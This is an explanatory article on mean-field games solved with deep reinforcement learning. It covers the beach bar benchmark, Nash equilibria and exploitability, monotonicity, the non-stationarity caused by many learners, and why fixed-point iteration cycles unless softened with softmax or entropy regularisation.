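# Deep Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games and the Non-Stationarity of Many Interacting Learners

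## What is a mean-field game, and what counts as solving one?

A mean-field game models a very large population of similar agents, each pursuing its own reward, which depends on what all the others do. Common applications include road traffic, financial markets and moving crowds. Games with many players are hard to solve because each player must account for every other player. A mean-field game avoids this by letting the number of players go to infinity, so that a typical agent faces the distribution of the whole population rather than individual opponents.

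The survey *Learning in Mean Field Games* (Laurière, Perrin and colleagues, 2024) credits the idea to the mathematicians Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions (2007) and to Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006), who worked in control engineering. In *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, Huang, Malhamé and Caines had in mind problems such as wireless power control and road traffic. Economists had studied games with a continuum of players since the 1960s, but mostly games in which everyone acts once. The name comes from statistical physics, where an average field replaces the separate forces that many particles exert on one particle.

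### Why the number of agents is the problem

A standard small example is the beach bar problem. People on a hot beach want to be near the bar but dislike a crowd. In the version that Magnino, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench-MFG*, use as a benchmark, the beach has seven positions, numbered 0 to 6, with the bar at position 3. At each step a person moves one place left, stays, or moves one place right (a = −1, 0 or 1), and a random nudge may add another step in either direction. The reward for taking action a at position x is

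r(x, a, μ) = −c₁|a| − c₂|x − 3|² − αμ(x)

where μ(x) is the share of the population at x. The first term is the effort of moving, the second the distance from the bar, the third the discomfort of the crowd. The positive weights c₁, c₂ and α set how much each matters.

At any moment, one person on the beach has 7 × 3 = 21 possible combinations of position and action. Two people have 441 joint combinations, ten have about 17 trillion, and for a hundred the number has 133 digits. In general, the joint space for N people has (|X| × |A|)^N elements, where |X| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Magnino and colleagues point out that this exponential growth makes standard multi-agent learning computationally infeasible for large populations.

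People on the beach care only how many others are at each position, not who they are, so seven head counts can replace the list of names and positions. A hundred people can still produce about 1.7 billion different sets of head counts, but that number grows roughly as the sixth power of N instead of exponentially. Letting N go to infinity simplifies the problem further. The random nudges average out across the population, so the share of people at each position follows a predictable path, and one person's move doesn't change any share. For a finite crowd, the resulting solution is an approximation that improves as N grows, under suitable assumptions.

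### The problem of a single agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves its behaviour by trial and error. Researchers usually model the agent's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states X, a set of actions A, a transition function p(x′ | x, a) giving the probability of reaching state x′ after taking action a in state x, and a reward function r(x, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

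A policy π(a | x) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the total reward the agent collects, either over a fixed number of steps T or over infinitely many steps. In the infinite case, a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1, so that the total stays finite. J(π) denotes the expected return of policy π, and an optimal policy maximizes J.

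Most of the algorithms work through the Q-function. Q(x, a) is the expected return of an agent that takes action a in state x and follows a given policy from then on. For an optimal policy the Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q(x, a) = r(x, a) + γ Σ p(x′ | x, a) max Q(x′, a′)

Here the sum runs over next states x′ and the maximum over next actions a′. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting optimally afterwards. An agent can act optimally by choosing the action with the highest optimal Q-value in each state. If p and r are known and the last step is fixed, backward induction computes the optimal Q-function exactly, working back from the last step. A model-free learner has no access to p or r, but it can use Q-learning, which after every step moves the estimate of Q(x, a) slightly towards the reward just received plus γ times the highest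 estimated value at the next state.

### The representative agent and the mean field

The beach fits this description except for the term αμ(x), which depends on everyone else. A mean-field game therefore adds a third argument, the distribution μ, to the reward and transition functions, which become r(x, a, μ) and p(x′ | x, a, μ). This distribution is called the mean field, and in some games it covers actions as well as states.

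The representative agent is typical of the population and too small to affect μ. Once the mean field is fixed, this agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, so any method for solving one can be used. Huang and colleagues build their theory on the same step. They treat the population's behaviour as an outside signal while the individual optimises, because one agent's influence on a large population is negligible.

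Influence does run in the other direction once everybody adopts the same policy. If the whole population follows πₜ at time t, the next mean field is

μₜ₊₁(x′) = Σₓ Σₐ μₜ(x) πₜ(a | x) p(x′ | x, a, μₜ)

The policy divides the share of people at each x among the actions, and the transition function determines where each portion goes. The new share at x′ is the sum of all the portions that arrive there. Repeating this calculation from a starting distribution μ₀ gives the mean-field flow μ₀, μ₁, μ₂ and so on.

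Suppose people start evenly spread over the seven positions, everyone walks towards the bar and stays there, and there are no random nudges. The share of people at the bar rises from 1/7 to 3/7, then 5/7, and reaches 1 after three steps. With α = 40, a value that Magnino and colleagues try, the crowding penalty at the bar rises from about 5.7 to 40, so nobody who foresaw this would keep following the policy.

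### Equilibrium

A solution has to be a way of behaving that people would keep to. A mean-field Nash equilibrium is a policy π together with a mean field μ such that:

1. π is a best response to μ, meaning that no other policy earns a higher return with μ fixed;
2. μ is the mean field that results when the whole population follows π.

Each condition is easy to meet alone. The first only requires solving an ordinary Markov decision process, and the second can be met with any policy, since every policy produces some mean field. Meeting both at once is harder. Huang and colleagues express this with two maps, one from a mean field to the best response against it and one from a policy to the mean field it generates. An equilibrium is a fixed point of the two maps applied in turn, so if everyone adopts the best response to the equilibrium mean field, they generate that same mean field.

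In a game that unfolds over time, the two maps also run in opposite directions. The best response is computed backwards from the end, using the future mean field, and the mean field is computed forwards from the start, using the policy. Because each computation depends on the other's result, algorithms for these games alternate between them.

A static game, in which each agent acts once, is small enough to solve by hand. Let each person on the beach choose a position once and for all, with no cost of moving, and take c₂ = 3 and α = 40. If two occupied positions gave different rewards, people at the worse one would have chosen the better one, so at equilibrium every occupied position must give the same reward and every empty position must give no more. Solving for the shares gives:

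| Distance from the bar | Share at each position | Distance penalty | Crowding penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 0 | 14 | −14 |
| 1 | 27.5% | 3 | 11 | −14 |
| 2 | 5% | 12 | 2 | −14 |
| 3 | 0% | 27 | 0 | −27 |

The equilibrium policy is random, so each person picks the bar with probability 0.35, for example. Laurière and colleagues note that games with finitely many states and actions usually have no equilibrium in deterministic policies.

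Random nudges and penalties for moving change these figures in the dynamic versions of the game. Two of these versions matter most. In a stationary game, the mean field stays constant over time while individual agents keep moving. The horizon is infinite, agents use the same policy at every time step, and the starting distribution is part of the solution. Magnino and colleagues treat the beach bar problem as a stationary game.

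A finite-horizon game starts from a given μ₀ and lasts T steps, and its solution is a sequence of policies with a matching mean-field flow. The policy has to depend on time, because the same position can be uncrowded at the first step and crowded at the fifth. It does not have to observe the crowd, because the starting distribution is known and, without random events that affect everyone at once, the agent can work out the whole flow in advance. *Fictitious Play for Mean Field Games* (Perrin, Perolat and colleagues, 2020) introduced the discrete dynamic beach bar in this setting, with 100 positions arranged in a ring, 15 time steps, an even spread at the start, and a crowding penalty of log μ(x) in place of αμ(x). *Solving Continuous Mean Field Games* (2025) uses a continuous version that replaces the positions with the interval from 0 to 1 and the share μ(x) with a population density.

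In cooperative mean-field control, by contrast, a planner picks one policy for everybody to maximise the average return. The planner therefore accounts for that policy's effect on μ, which a selfish agent ignores. On the static beach, the planner would put 27.5% of people at the bar instead of 35%.

### Exploitability

An algorithm rarely lands exactly on an equilibrium, so researchers need a measure of how far off it is. The usual one is exploitability. Write μ^π for the mean field that arises when everyone follows π, and J(π′, μ) for the expected return of policy π′ against mean field μ. Then

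exploitability(π) = max J(π′, μ^π) − J(π, μ^π)

with the maximum over all policies π′. This is the most that one agent could gain by deviating while everybody else keeps to π. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when π is an equilibrium policy. If the figure is ε, then nobody can gain more than ε by switching.

On the static beach, if everyone stands at the bar, each person gets −40, while someone who moves one place away gets −3, so the exploitability is 37. If people spread evenly over the seven positions, they get about −17.7 on average, while someone who goes to the bar instead gets about −5.7, so the exploitability is 12. The distribution in the table has an exploitability of zero.

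Laurière and colleagues warn against relying on small changes in the mean field between iterations to decide when to stop, since some algorithms take smaller and smaller steps by design, whether or not they are near an equilibrium. Exploitability avoids this problem. Computing it requires a best response to μ^π, which for large problems is itself an estimate, but does not require knowing the equilibrium.

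A weakness of exploitability is that it depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward doubles it, so, as Perrin and colleagues stress, its absolute value means little. A value of 0.5 may be excellent in one game and poor in another. Comparisons make sense within a game, for instance with the exploitability of the initial policy.

### Monotonicity

Some mean-field games have several equilibria, and many algorithms fail to reach any. Most of the convergence proofs rely on a condition due to Lasry and Lions. It applies when the transitions do not depend on the mean field and the reward splits into two parts, r(x, a, μ) = ψ(x, a) + g(x, μ), so that the crowd enters only through g. The game is monotone if, for any two distributions μ and ν,

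Σₓ (g(x, μ) − g(x, ν)) (μ(x) − ν(x)) ≤ 0

and strictly monotone if the sum is negative whenever μ and ν differ. Roughly, where μ has more people than ν, the reward under μ tends to be lower. Crowds make a place worse.

For the beach bar the crowding term is g(x, μ) = −αμ(x), and substituting it gives

−α Σₓ (μ(x) − ν(x))²

The beach bar game is strictly monotone because α is positive and the sum of squares is positive unless μ and ν are identical. The logarithmic penalty of Perrin and colleagues also satisfies this condition, because the logarithm increases with μ(x).

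In a finite-horizon game with a given start, strict monotonicity leaves room for only one equilibrium flow. Suppose there were two equilibria, π with flow μ and π′ with flow ν. Each policy does at least as well against its own crowd as the other policy would:

J(π, μ) ≥ J(π′, μ) and J(π′, ν) ≥ J(π, ν)

Add the two inequalities. Because the transitions ignore the crowd, an agent that follows π is at x with probability μₜ(x) whichever crowd surrounds it, and likewise for π′ and νₜ. The ψ terms cancel, which leaves

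Σₜ Σₓ (g(x, μₜ) − g(x, νₜ)) (μₜ(x) − νₜ(x)) ≥ 0

But strict monotonicity makes this sum negative unless μₜ and νₜ agree at every step. So the two flows are the same.

The argument fails if the crowding term changes sign. Magnino and colleagues include a beach with two bars where people enjoy company, so the last term of the reward becomes +αμ(x). The sum in the definition is then positive. The population can gather at either bar, and once it has, nobody wants to leave. Two of the algorithms they ran on this game reached different equilibria. In such a game, low exploitability shows that a policy is close to some equilibrium, but not which one.

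Monotonicity is sufficient for a unique equilibrium but not necessary. *On Monotonicity Conditions for Mean Field Games* (Graber and Mészáros, 2022) proposes two further conditions for uniqueness and shows with simple examples that they differ from each other and from the Lasry–Lions condition. The restriction on transitions excludes any game in which the crowd physically blocks movement, as well as epidemic models in which the risk of infection rises with the number of people infected.

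### The deep reinforcement learning components

With seven positions and three actions, the stationary Q-function fits in a table of 21 numbers. A table does not work when states are continuous or very numerous, because the agent will never visit most of them. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which can estimate values for states the agent has not visited.

A deep Q-network (DQN) takes a state and outputs an estimated Q-value for each action. Training reduces the squared difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation.

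A replay buffer stores past steps, each recorded as a state, action, reward and next state. Training draws random batches from it, so an update does not depend on a run of nearly identical consecutive steps.

A target network is a copy of the Q-network that supplies the values on the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. The algorithm updates the copy only occasionally, so the training target stays fixed between updates.

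An actor-critic method trains one network, the actor, to output the policy and another, the critic, to estimate the values that guide the actor's updates. This suits continuous actions, where searching all actions for the best one is impractical. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) discourages updates that change the action probabilities too much. Soft actor-critic (SAC) adds a reward for randomness in the policy and reuses past experience from a replay buffer.

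## Why do many learners make the environment non-stationary?

Q-learning assumes that the reward and transition functions stay fixed during training. When several agents learn in one environment, this assumption fails for each of them, even though the rules of the game never change.

### What one agent experiences

In a game with N agents, agent i chooses an action aᵢ at each step while the other N − 1 agents choose a joint action a₋ᵢ. The rules fix agent i's reward r(x, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) and the transition probabilities p(x′ | x, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ), where x now describes the whole environment. The other agents choose a₋ᵢ with probability π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | x), which is the product of their individual probabilities πⱼ(aⱼ | x) if they choose independently.

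Agent i controls only aᵢ, so it experiences an average over everything the others might do:

rᵢ(x, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | x) r(x, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

pᵢ(x′ | x, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | x) p(x′ | x, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Both sums average fixed functions, r and p, over a₋ᵢ, using weights π₋ᵢ that come from the other agents' current policies. Both averages can change whenever one of those agents updates its policy. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017) write one agent's Bellman equation in this form in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* and identify π₋ᵢ as its non-stationary part.

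*Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) uses rock-paper-scissors as an example, which shows the effect with two players. Suppose a win counts 1 and a loss −1, and the opponent plays paper 60% of the time and rock and scissors 20% each. Scissors then earns 0.4 on average, so the learner switches to it. The opponent notices and moves to 60% rock, after which scissors earns −0.4. The two can keep adapting to each other like this indefinitely.

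The survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) stresses that this change comes from the structured learning of the other agents. In this example, the opponent is reacting to the learner itself. Averaging over more games doesn't fix the problem, because the change isn't random noise. The Markov assumption also fails, as *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out, because the best action in state x depends on what the other agents currently do, which x doesn't record.

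### What this breaks

The usual argument that Q-learning converges uses an operator B, which takes a Q-function and returns the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. If two Q-functions differ by at most d, applying B to both leaves them differing by at most γd, where the discount factor γ is less than 1. Repeating B therefore shrinks the distance to the optimal Q-function, the only function that B leaves unchanged. Q-learning carries out a noisy, partial version of B at each step. The noise averages out if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and reduces its learning rate at a suitable pace.

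With other learners present, B changes over time. Suppose their updates shift the optimal Q-function by at most Δ between one application of B and the next. If the current error is at most e, the next is at most γ(e + Δ), so the bound levels off at γΔ/(1 − γ) instead of falling to zero. For γ = 0.99 that is 99Δ. The bound therefore guarantees close tracking only when the optimal Q-function changes slowly. This fits the overview *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which reports that agents that ignore each other's learning may fail to converge, except in a few special settings, yet often perform acceptably in practice.

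A replay buffer adds another problem because it holds steps from many earlier combinations of policies. On the static beach with α = 40, a person at the bar gets about −5.7 when the crowd is evenly spread and −40 when everyone stands there. If half the samples come from each situation, a network that fits them will estimate about −22.9, a reward that nobody at the bar received in either situation. Deliberate averaging over past crowds can help a population settle, but here the mixture depends on what the buffer happens to contain.

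Fresh samples don't fully solve this problem, because the training target also includes an estimated value. A DQN takes that value from its target network, which learned it while the other agents were behaving differently. In a single-agent problem, the target moves only because the learner's own estimates improve, but with many learners it would move even if those estimates were exact. Foerster and colleagues give outdated values as one reason why agents without a replay buffer did badly in their experiments. When such an agent explored, it reached states whose values it had not updated for many iterations, and it based new estimates on those outdated values.

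### Remedies from multi-agent learning

Foerster and colleagues tried two ways of keeping the buffer. In one, importance weighting, the algorithm stores with each step the probability with which the other agents chose their joint action. On replay, it multiplies the loss by the ratio of the current probability to the stored one, so most outdated steps have little effect. The ratio is a product over agents, so it varies widely. If each of 99 other agents is now 10% more likely to take its recorded action, the weight is about 12,500, and if each is 10% less likely, it is about 0.00003. Even with at most five agents, the researchers had to clip and rescale the weights.

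Their other method supplies the missing information about the other agents' policies by adding a "fingerprint" to each agent's input. The fingerprint consists of the training iteration and the exploration rate, which is the probability of taking a random action. The full weights of everyone's networks would be far too large an input, but a label for the stage of training is enough to tell the policies apart because the buffer only contains policies that actually occurred, one after another.

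The tests used small battles in the strategy game StarCraft, three marines against three and five against five, with a separate learner controlling each marine on one side. Ordinary replay beat no replay in every case, so stale data did less harm than having no buffer. With networks that saw only the current observation, fingerprints improved performance greatly and importance weighting slightly, and combining them added nothing further. Gains were smaller for recurrent networks, which keep a memory of the episode. In the three-against-three battles neither method helped them, apparently because teammates' random-looking moves already showed that a sample came from early in training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists fingerprints as a remedy.

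Older surveys place these methods among many others. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) sorts the approaches into ignoring the change, forgetting old information, responding to particular types of opponent, learning models of opponents, and theory of mind, in which the learner reasons about opponents who reason about it. Two years later, Papoudakis and colleagues grouped the deep learning methods into five families:

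- Centralised critics receive every agent's observations and actions during training, so the others' behaviour becomes an input instead of an unexplained change. Each actor still uses only its own observations.
- Decentralised methods include the replay corrections above and self-play, in which an agent trains against current and earlier copies of itself so that it learns to handle a range of opponents.
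- Opponent modelling predicts what the others will do. One version, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), optimises an agent's return against the policy that its opponent will have after the opponent's next update.
- Meta-learning searches for initial network weights from which a few updates are enough to adapt.
- Communication lets agents exchange information about their observations and intentions.

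Few of these methods suit large populations of agents. Of the 18 that Papoudakis and colleagues compare, seven handle exactly two agents, and none was tested with a changing number of agents. Each added agent enlarges the input to a centralised critic and increases the work of modelling opponents individually.

### Three kinds of change

Mean-field games avoid this growth by replacing the individual policies with one distribution. However, researchers in this field often use "non-stationary" for something other than the effect of learning. The finite-horizon beach, with people evenly spread at the start and no individual random nudges, shows three different ways in which the share of people at the bar can change:

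| Situation | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training, everyone stays put | 14% | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Later in training, everyone walks to the bar | 14% | 43% | 71% | 100% |
| Everyone walks to the bar, but a gust of wind stops them all at the first move | 14% | 14% | 43% | 71% |

Non-stationarity across training is the jump at step 2 from 14% to 71% when the population switches from staying to walking. The averages rᵢ and pᵢ describe this problem, which ends if the policies stop changing.

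The rise from 14% to 100% while everybody keeps to the walking policy is an example of non-stationarity within an episode. This kind of non-stationarity can persist at equilibrium, when nobody is learning any more. Laurière and colleagues note that the best policy then generally depends on time, even if the functions r and p do not. If the flow is predictable, including the time step in the agent's state makes the problem an ordinary Markov decision process again.

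The gust is an example of common noise. *Recurrent Structural Policy Gradient for Partially Observable Mean Field Games* (Wibault, Forkel and colleagues, 2026) explains that random events that affect individuals separately average out over the population, while a shared shock makes the mean-field flow random. The paper treats a random starting distribution as part of the common noise because it has the same effect. With common noise, an agent can no longer infer the population's distribution from the time alone. At step 2 the bar may hold 43% or 71% of the population, and the agent may have to observe which.

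In papers with "non-stationary mean-field games" in the title, "non-stationary" usually refers to change within an episode. *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Mean Field Games* (Mishra, Vasal and Vishwanath, 2020) studies a finite-horizon game whose mean field varies from step to step, and computes policies backwards from the last step. The "non-stationary dynamics" in the subtitle of *Solving Continuous Mean Field Games* also refers to change within an episode. Wibault and colleagues also call a single agent's problem non-stationary when the population's policy is fixed, so that no other agent is learning.

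Change within an episode can still be difficult for a learner. *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Discrete-Time Linear-Quadratic Mean-Field Games* (uz Zaman, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies a game in which agents are penalized for their distance from the population average over an infinite horizon. An agent's best current action depends on all future averages, which standard algorithms that learn forward in time cannot provide. The paper proves that, under a condition on the game's coefficients, the equilibrium average is multiplied by the same matrix at every step. The current average then determines all later ones, so adding it to the agent's state gives the learner enough information to choose its action.

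Time steps and training iterations are also easy to confuse because some algorithms merge them. Laurière and colleagues point out that several methods for stationary games advance the population by one time step per training iteration. In a finite-horizon game, each iteration instead updates the policies and mean fields for all time steps.

### What the mean-field limit removes and what it leaves

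For a hundred people with three actions each, the sums in rᵢ and pᵢ run over 3⁹⁹ joint actions, a 48-digit number. If everyone follows the same policy and people affect one another only through their distribution, the mean-field limit replaces these sums with r(x, a, μ) and p(x′ | x, a, μ), so the agent no longer has to track individuals.

The limit also removes the random variation of a finite crowd. If each of 100 people independently goes to the bar with probability 0.35, the share who go typically varies by about 4.8 percentage points, which changes the crowding penalty by 1.9 when α = 40. With 10,000 people, the variation is a tenth as large.

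In the mean-field limit, an agent's own influence also disappears, so the crowd doesn't react when one agent tries something new. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, the learner's switch to scissors caused the opponent to switch to rock. Without such reactions, an agent would gain nothing from LOLA's calculation of how its opponents will learn.

But the mean field still moves when the population updates its policy. If everyone shares one policy, they all change at once. On the static beach, the best response to a crowd at the bar is to stand one place away, which gives a reward of −3. If the whole population moves to the same neighbouring position, the reward there drops to −43, while the reward at the bar rises to 0. Repeating such updates can make the population oscillate.

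The mean-field formulation lets an algorithm control when the environment changes. uz Zaman and colleagues describe how the algorithm can compute a best response to a fixed mean-field flow before updating the flow. Until that update, all the samples come from the same environment, so the convergence argument for Q-learning applies again.

### Where the mean field enters

After such an update, how much old experience remains useful depends on how the crowd affects the agent. In the beach bar problem, μ affects only the reward. Someone who steps left from position 4 has the same chance of reaching position 3 whether the beach is empty or full, so only r is out of date in a stored step (x, a, r, x′). A learner that can evaluate the reward function can recompute r for the new mean field and keep the rest, but a fully model-free learner would have to collect new rewards.

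When the transitions depend on μ, the stored next states become outdated too. For example, one benchmark game from Magnino and colleagues models an epidemic. Each agent is either susceptible or infected and chooses one of five levels of social activity u, from 0 to 1. A susceptible agent becomes infected with probability βu times the infected share of the population. The reward is u, minus a penalty C while infected. In their experiments, β = 0.5, C = 5 and the chance of recovery is 10% per step. A fully active agent therefore has a 5% risk of infection per step when a tenth of the population is infected, and a 30% risk when six tenths are. Samples from the early phase would make going out look much too safe. The mistake is serious because an infection lasts ten steps on average, for a total penalty of 50 before discounting, while activity earns at most 1 per step.

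In another of their games, agents cross a five-by-five grid to reach a corner, and crowds block the way. The chance of entering a cell falls steadily as the share of the population already there rises, reaching zero at 18%. The reward function does not contain μ, but the crowd still determines how long the journey takes. Magnino and colleagues note that researchers have studied such games less than those in which the crowd affects only the reward.

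## Why does training against the latest population fail to settle?

Holding the mean field fixed during each round of training keeps the environment stationary, but the rounds still have to lead to an equilibrium. The simplest scheme, fixed-point iteration, repeats two steps:

1. compute a best response to the current mean field;
2. replace the mean field with the one that arises when the whole population adopts that response.

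If a round leaves the mean field unchanged, the iteration has reached an equilibrium. In a deep reinforcement learning version, each round consists of a full training run, for instance with a DQN, followed by a simulation of many agents who follow the trained policy. Laurière and colleagues treat this iteration as the basic method and note that researchers introduced variants because it does not always converge.

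### A game with two places

Suppose everyone chooses once between two places, A and B, and each person's reward is minus the share of people at the place they chose. The only equilibrium is an even split. The game is strictly monotone because the reward at a place falls as more people choose it.

If 60% of people start at A and 40% at B, the best response is to go to B with certainty because it is less crowded. Once everyone does so, A is empty, so the next best response is to go to A. The population then moves back and forth forever.

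The iteration also increases exploitability. With the initial 60/40 split, people get −0.52 on average and someone who goes to B gets −0.40, so the exploitability is 0.12. After one round, everyone gets −1 and a lone deviator would get 0, so the exploitability rises to 1, the highest possible in this game, and stays there.

*Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cui and Koeppl, 2021) introduces the problem with the same game, calling the places left and right. The cycle arises because the whole population responds at once to where the crowd is, and that response moves the crowd. Every best response is already exact, so a better network or more samples would produce the same cycle.

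### The contraction condition

Write Γ(μ) for the mean field after one round that starts from μ, and measure the distance between two mean fields by the share of people who would have to move to turn one into the other. Γ is a contraction if there is a number κ below 1 such that, for any two mean fields μ and ν,

distance(Γ(μ), Γ(ν)) ≤ κ · distance(μ, ν)

The operator B in the convergence argument for Q-learning has this property, with γ in place of κ. For the game, the property means that there is exactly one equilibrium and that each round multiplies the distance to it by at most κ.

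The condition is easier to interpret if we split Γ into its two steps. Suppose changing the mean field by some distance changes the best response by at most c₁ times that distance, and changing the policy changes the resulting mean field by at most c₂ times as much. Then Γ is a contraction if c₁c₂ < 1. The constant c₁ measures how sharply individuals react to the crowd, and c₂ measures how much their reaction changes the crowd. *Learning Mean-Field Games* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar condition, d₁d₂ + d₃ < 1. The term d₃ appears because the second step in that paper advances the population by a single time step, so the new mean field also depends directly on the old one.

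### Why finite games fail the condition

In the two-place game, everyone goes to B if A holds 50.1% of people, and everyone goes to A if A holds 49.9%. A difference of 0.2 percentage points in the mean field therefore becomes a difference of 100 points, which is 500 times as large. This ratio grows without limit as the two starting points approach an even split, so no finite c₁ exists.

Cui and Koeppl prove that this is the general case when there are finitely many states, actions and time steps. Their theorem covers any rule that selects best responses from a finite set of policies, such as taking the first optimal action or dividing probability evenly among the optimal ones. Under such a rule, Γ is either constant or not Lipschitz continuous. Without Lipschitz continuity, the distance between two outputs can be arbitrarily many times the distance between their inputs.

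Finitely many policies can produce only finitely many mean fields. So if Γ takes two different values, its value must jump somewhere on the straight line between the two starting points. The jump has a minimum size, however close together the starting points on either side of it are.

Magnino and colleagues prove a matching lemma for stationary games. If every mean field has exactly one best response, and that response varies continuously with the mean field, then all mean fields have the same best response. A unique best response must be deterministic, and a finite game has only finitely many deterministic policies. The seven-position beach with three actions, for example, has 3⁷ = 2,187 of them. A response that varies continuously cannot jump from one of these policies to another, so it never changes.

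The benchmark therefore includes a contractive game that is trivial by design. Each agent occupies one of two states and can stay or switch. Switching reduces its reward by C, and crowding reduces it by at most α at each step. Escaping the crowd forever would avoid at most α/(1 − γ) in discounted penalties, so if C exceeds that amount, staying is best whatever the other agents do. Occasional random resets keep the population evenly split, and fixed-point iteration finds the equilibrium in one round.

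These results concern finite action sets. With continuous actions, an agent can respond to a slightly larger crowd by moving slightly more. *A General Framework for Learning Mean-Field Games* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2020) gives linear-quadratic games and games with strongly concave action values as cases where the best response is unique and can be a nontrivial contraction.

An iteration can also converge without being a contraction. If one policy is strictly best at equilibrium, it remains best when the crowd changes a little, so an iteration that gets close enough reaches the equilibrium and stays there. The two-place game is difficult because people are indifferent between A and B at its equilibrium, and the best response jumps at exactly that point.

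This may explain why fixed-point iteration did well on many of the games that Magnino and colleagues generated at random. On two types of game with 25 states and 10 actions, its average exploitability over ten games was below 0.001. On one type with five states and five actions, it averaged 1.65 but varied greatly from game to game, with a standard deviation of 3.3. The researchers recommend always running plain fixed-point iteration first, because a more elaborate method may be unnecessary.

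### A softer response

If the jump causes the cycling, an obvious repair is to remove it. A softmax response, also known as a Boltzmann policy, gives every action some probability and favours those with higher values:

π(a | x) = exp(Q(x, a)/η) / Σ exp(Q(x, a′)/η)

The sum runs over all actions a′, and Q is the optimal Q-function for the current mean field. The temperature η sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. The policy approaches a best response as η approaches 0, and uniform random choice as η grows.

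In the two-place game, let m be the share of people at A. The reward at B exceeds the reward at A by 2m − 1, so after one round the new share at A is

f(m) = 1 / (1 + exp((2m − 1)/η))

At the even split, this function has slope −1/(2η). A small deviation from equilibrium therefore changes sign each round and is multiplied by 1/(2η), so it dies out if η exceeds 1/2. The slope is no steeper anywhere else, so in this game the iteration then converges from every starting point. The table shows the share of people at A:

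| Round | Best response | η = 0.25 | η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 0% | 31% | 45% |
| 2 | 100% | 82% | 52% |
| 3 | 0% | 7% | 49% |
| 4 | 100% | 97% | 51% |

At η = 0.25 the response is continuous but still so steep that the population ends up alternating between about 2% and 98%. Smoothing the response lets the population settle only if it also makes the response shallow enough.

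Cui and Koeppl prove that a high enough temperature always works if rewards and transitions are Lipschitz continuous in the mean field. When the policy at infinite temperature is uniform, their sufficient condition is

η > |A| (|A| − 1) K_Q K_Ψ / 2

where |A| is the number of actions, K_Q bounds how fast the Q-values change with the mean field, and K_Ψ bounds how fast the mean field changes with the policy. In the two-place game both constants are 1, so the formula demands η > 1, twice what is needed. The researchers found a similar gap in a version that penalises one side twice as heavily. Their theory guaranteed convergence above 1, and they observed it from about 0.7.

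### Entropy regularisation and its bias

Changing the agent's reward can also produce the softmax formula. Entropy regularisation subtracts η log(π(a | x)/q(a | x)) from the reward at each step, where q is a reference policy, or prior. If q is uniform, this rewards random behaviour, as in SAC. The optimal policy for the new reward is a softmax weighted by q, but its Q-values include the regularisation terms from future steps. The two methods coincide in a one-shot game because it has no future steps.

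In both methods, what the iteration converges to is an equilibrium of an altered problem. The original two-place game hides this, because its true equilibrium happens to be uniform. Suppose instead that A carries a bonus of 0.2. At the true equilibrium the two places are equally good:

0.2 − m = −(1 − m), so m = 0.6

At η = 1, the regularised equilibrium solves m = 1/(1 + exp(2m − 1.2)), so the share at A is m ≈ 0.533. Too many people remain at B, where the reward is about 0.13 lower, and the exploitability is about 0.06. Lowering the temperature η reduces the bias, but the iteration stops settling at about η = 0.5, where the share at A is still only about 0.55.

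Cui and Koeppl prove that regularised equilibria approach true ones as the temperature η goes to 0, and become good approximate equilibria for large finite populations. But their convergence guarantee needs η to be large. Whether any temperature is both low enough for a good approximation and high enough to guarantee convergence depends on the game.

### Smoothed Q-learning

Two years earlier, *Learning Mean-Field Games* had introduced a softmax for a different reason: choosing the best action magnifies errors in the learner's Q-value estimates. If two actions both have a value of 1, a rule that picks the best action and splits ties evenly gives each a probability of one half, but if the learner estimates the values as 1 and 0.999, the same rule gives the first action all the probability.

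The paper's algorithm, GMF-Q, looks for stationary equilibria and lets rewards and transitions depend on the joint distribution of states and actions. It assumes access to a simulator that accepts any population distribution. Each outer iteration has four steps:

1. run Q-learning with the population distribution held fixed;
2. turn the estimated Q-values into a softmax policy;
3. use the simulator to advance the population by one step under that policy;
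4. round the new distribution to the nearest point on a finite grid.

The grid is there for the convergence proof. Across all possible distributions, the gap between the best and second-best actions can be arbitrarily small, so no fixed temperature would keep the softmax close to a best response for all of them. On a finite grid the gap has a positive minimum, so a low enough temperature suffices. In the extended 2020 paper's experiments, the grid is just rounding to four digits.

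GMF-Q provably gets close to the equilibrium with high probability if d₁d₂ + d₃ < 1 for the unsmoothed best response. In a finite game, however, the jump argument implies that a best response that meets this condition cannot vary with the population. The guarantee therefore covers very few interesting games, although the algorithm may still work on others.

The main experiment is a repeated auction for advertising space. Advertisers compete for a slot in groups of five. Each has one of ten budget levels and chooses one of ten bids. The winner pays the second-highest bid and incurs a penalty if this exceeds its budget. GMF-Q settled after about 10 outer iterations, while the version without smoothing kept fluctuating even with 10,000 Q-learning steps per outer iteration. With the same number of steps, GMF-Q's Q-table differed by about 10% from one computed with knowledge of the model.

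The researchers also compared policies in games with finitely many players, measuring error as the average relative gain from deviating. With 20 players, the error was 0.065 for GMF-Q, 0.101 for MF-Q (which learns from the average action of the other players), and 0.220 for independent learners that ignore each other. But in their 2020 paper, Guo and colleagues report the same three figures for a different game, so it is unclear which game the figures come from.

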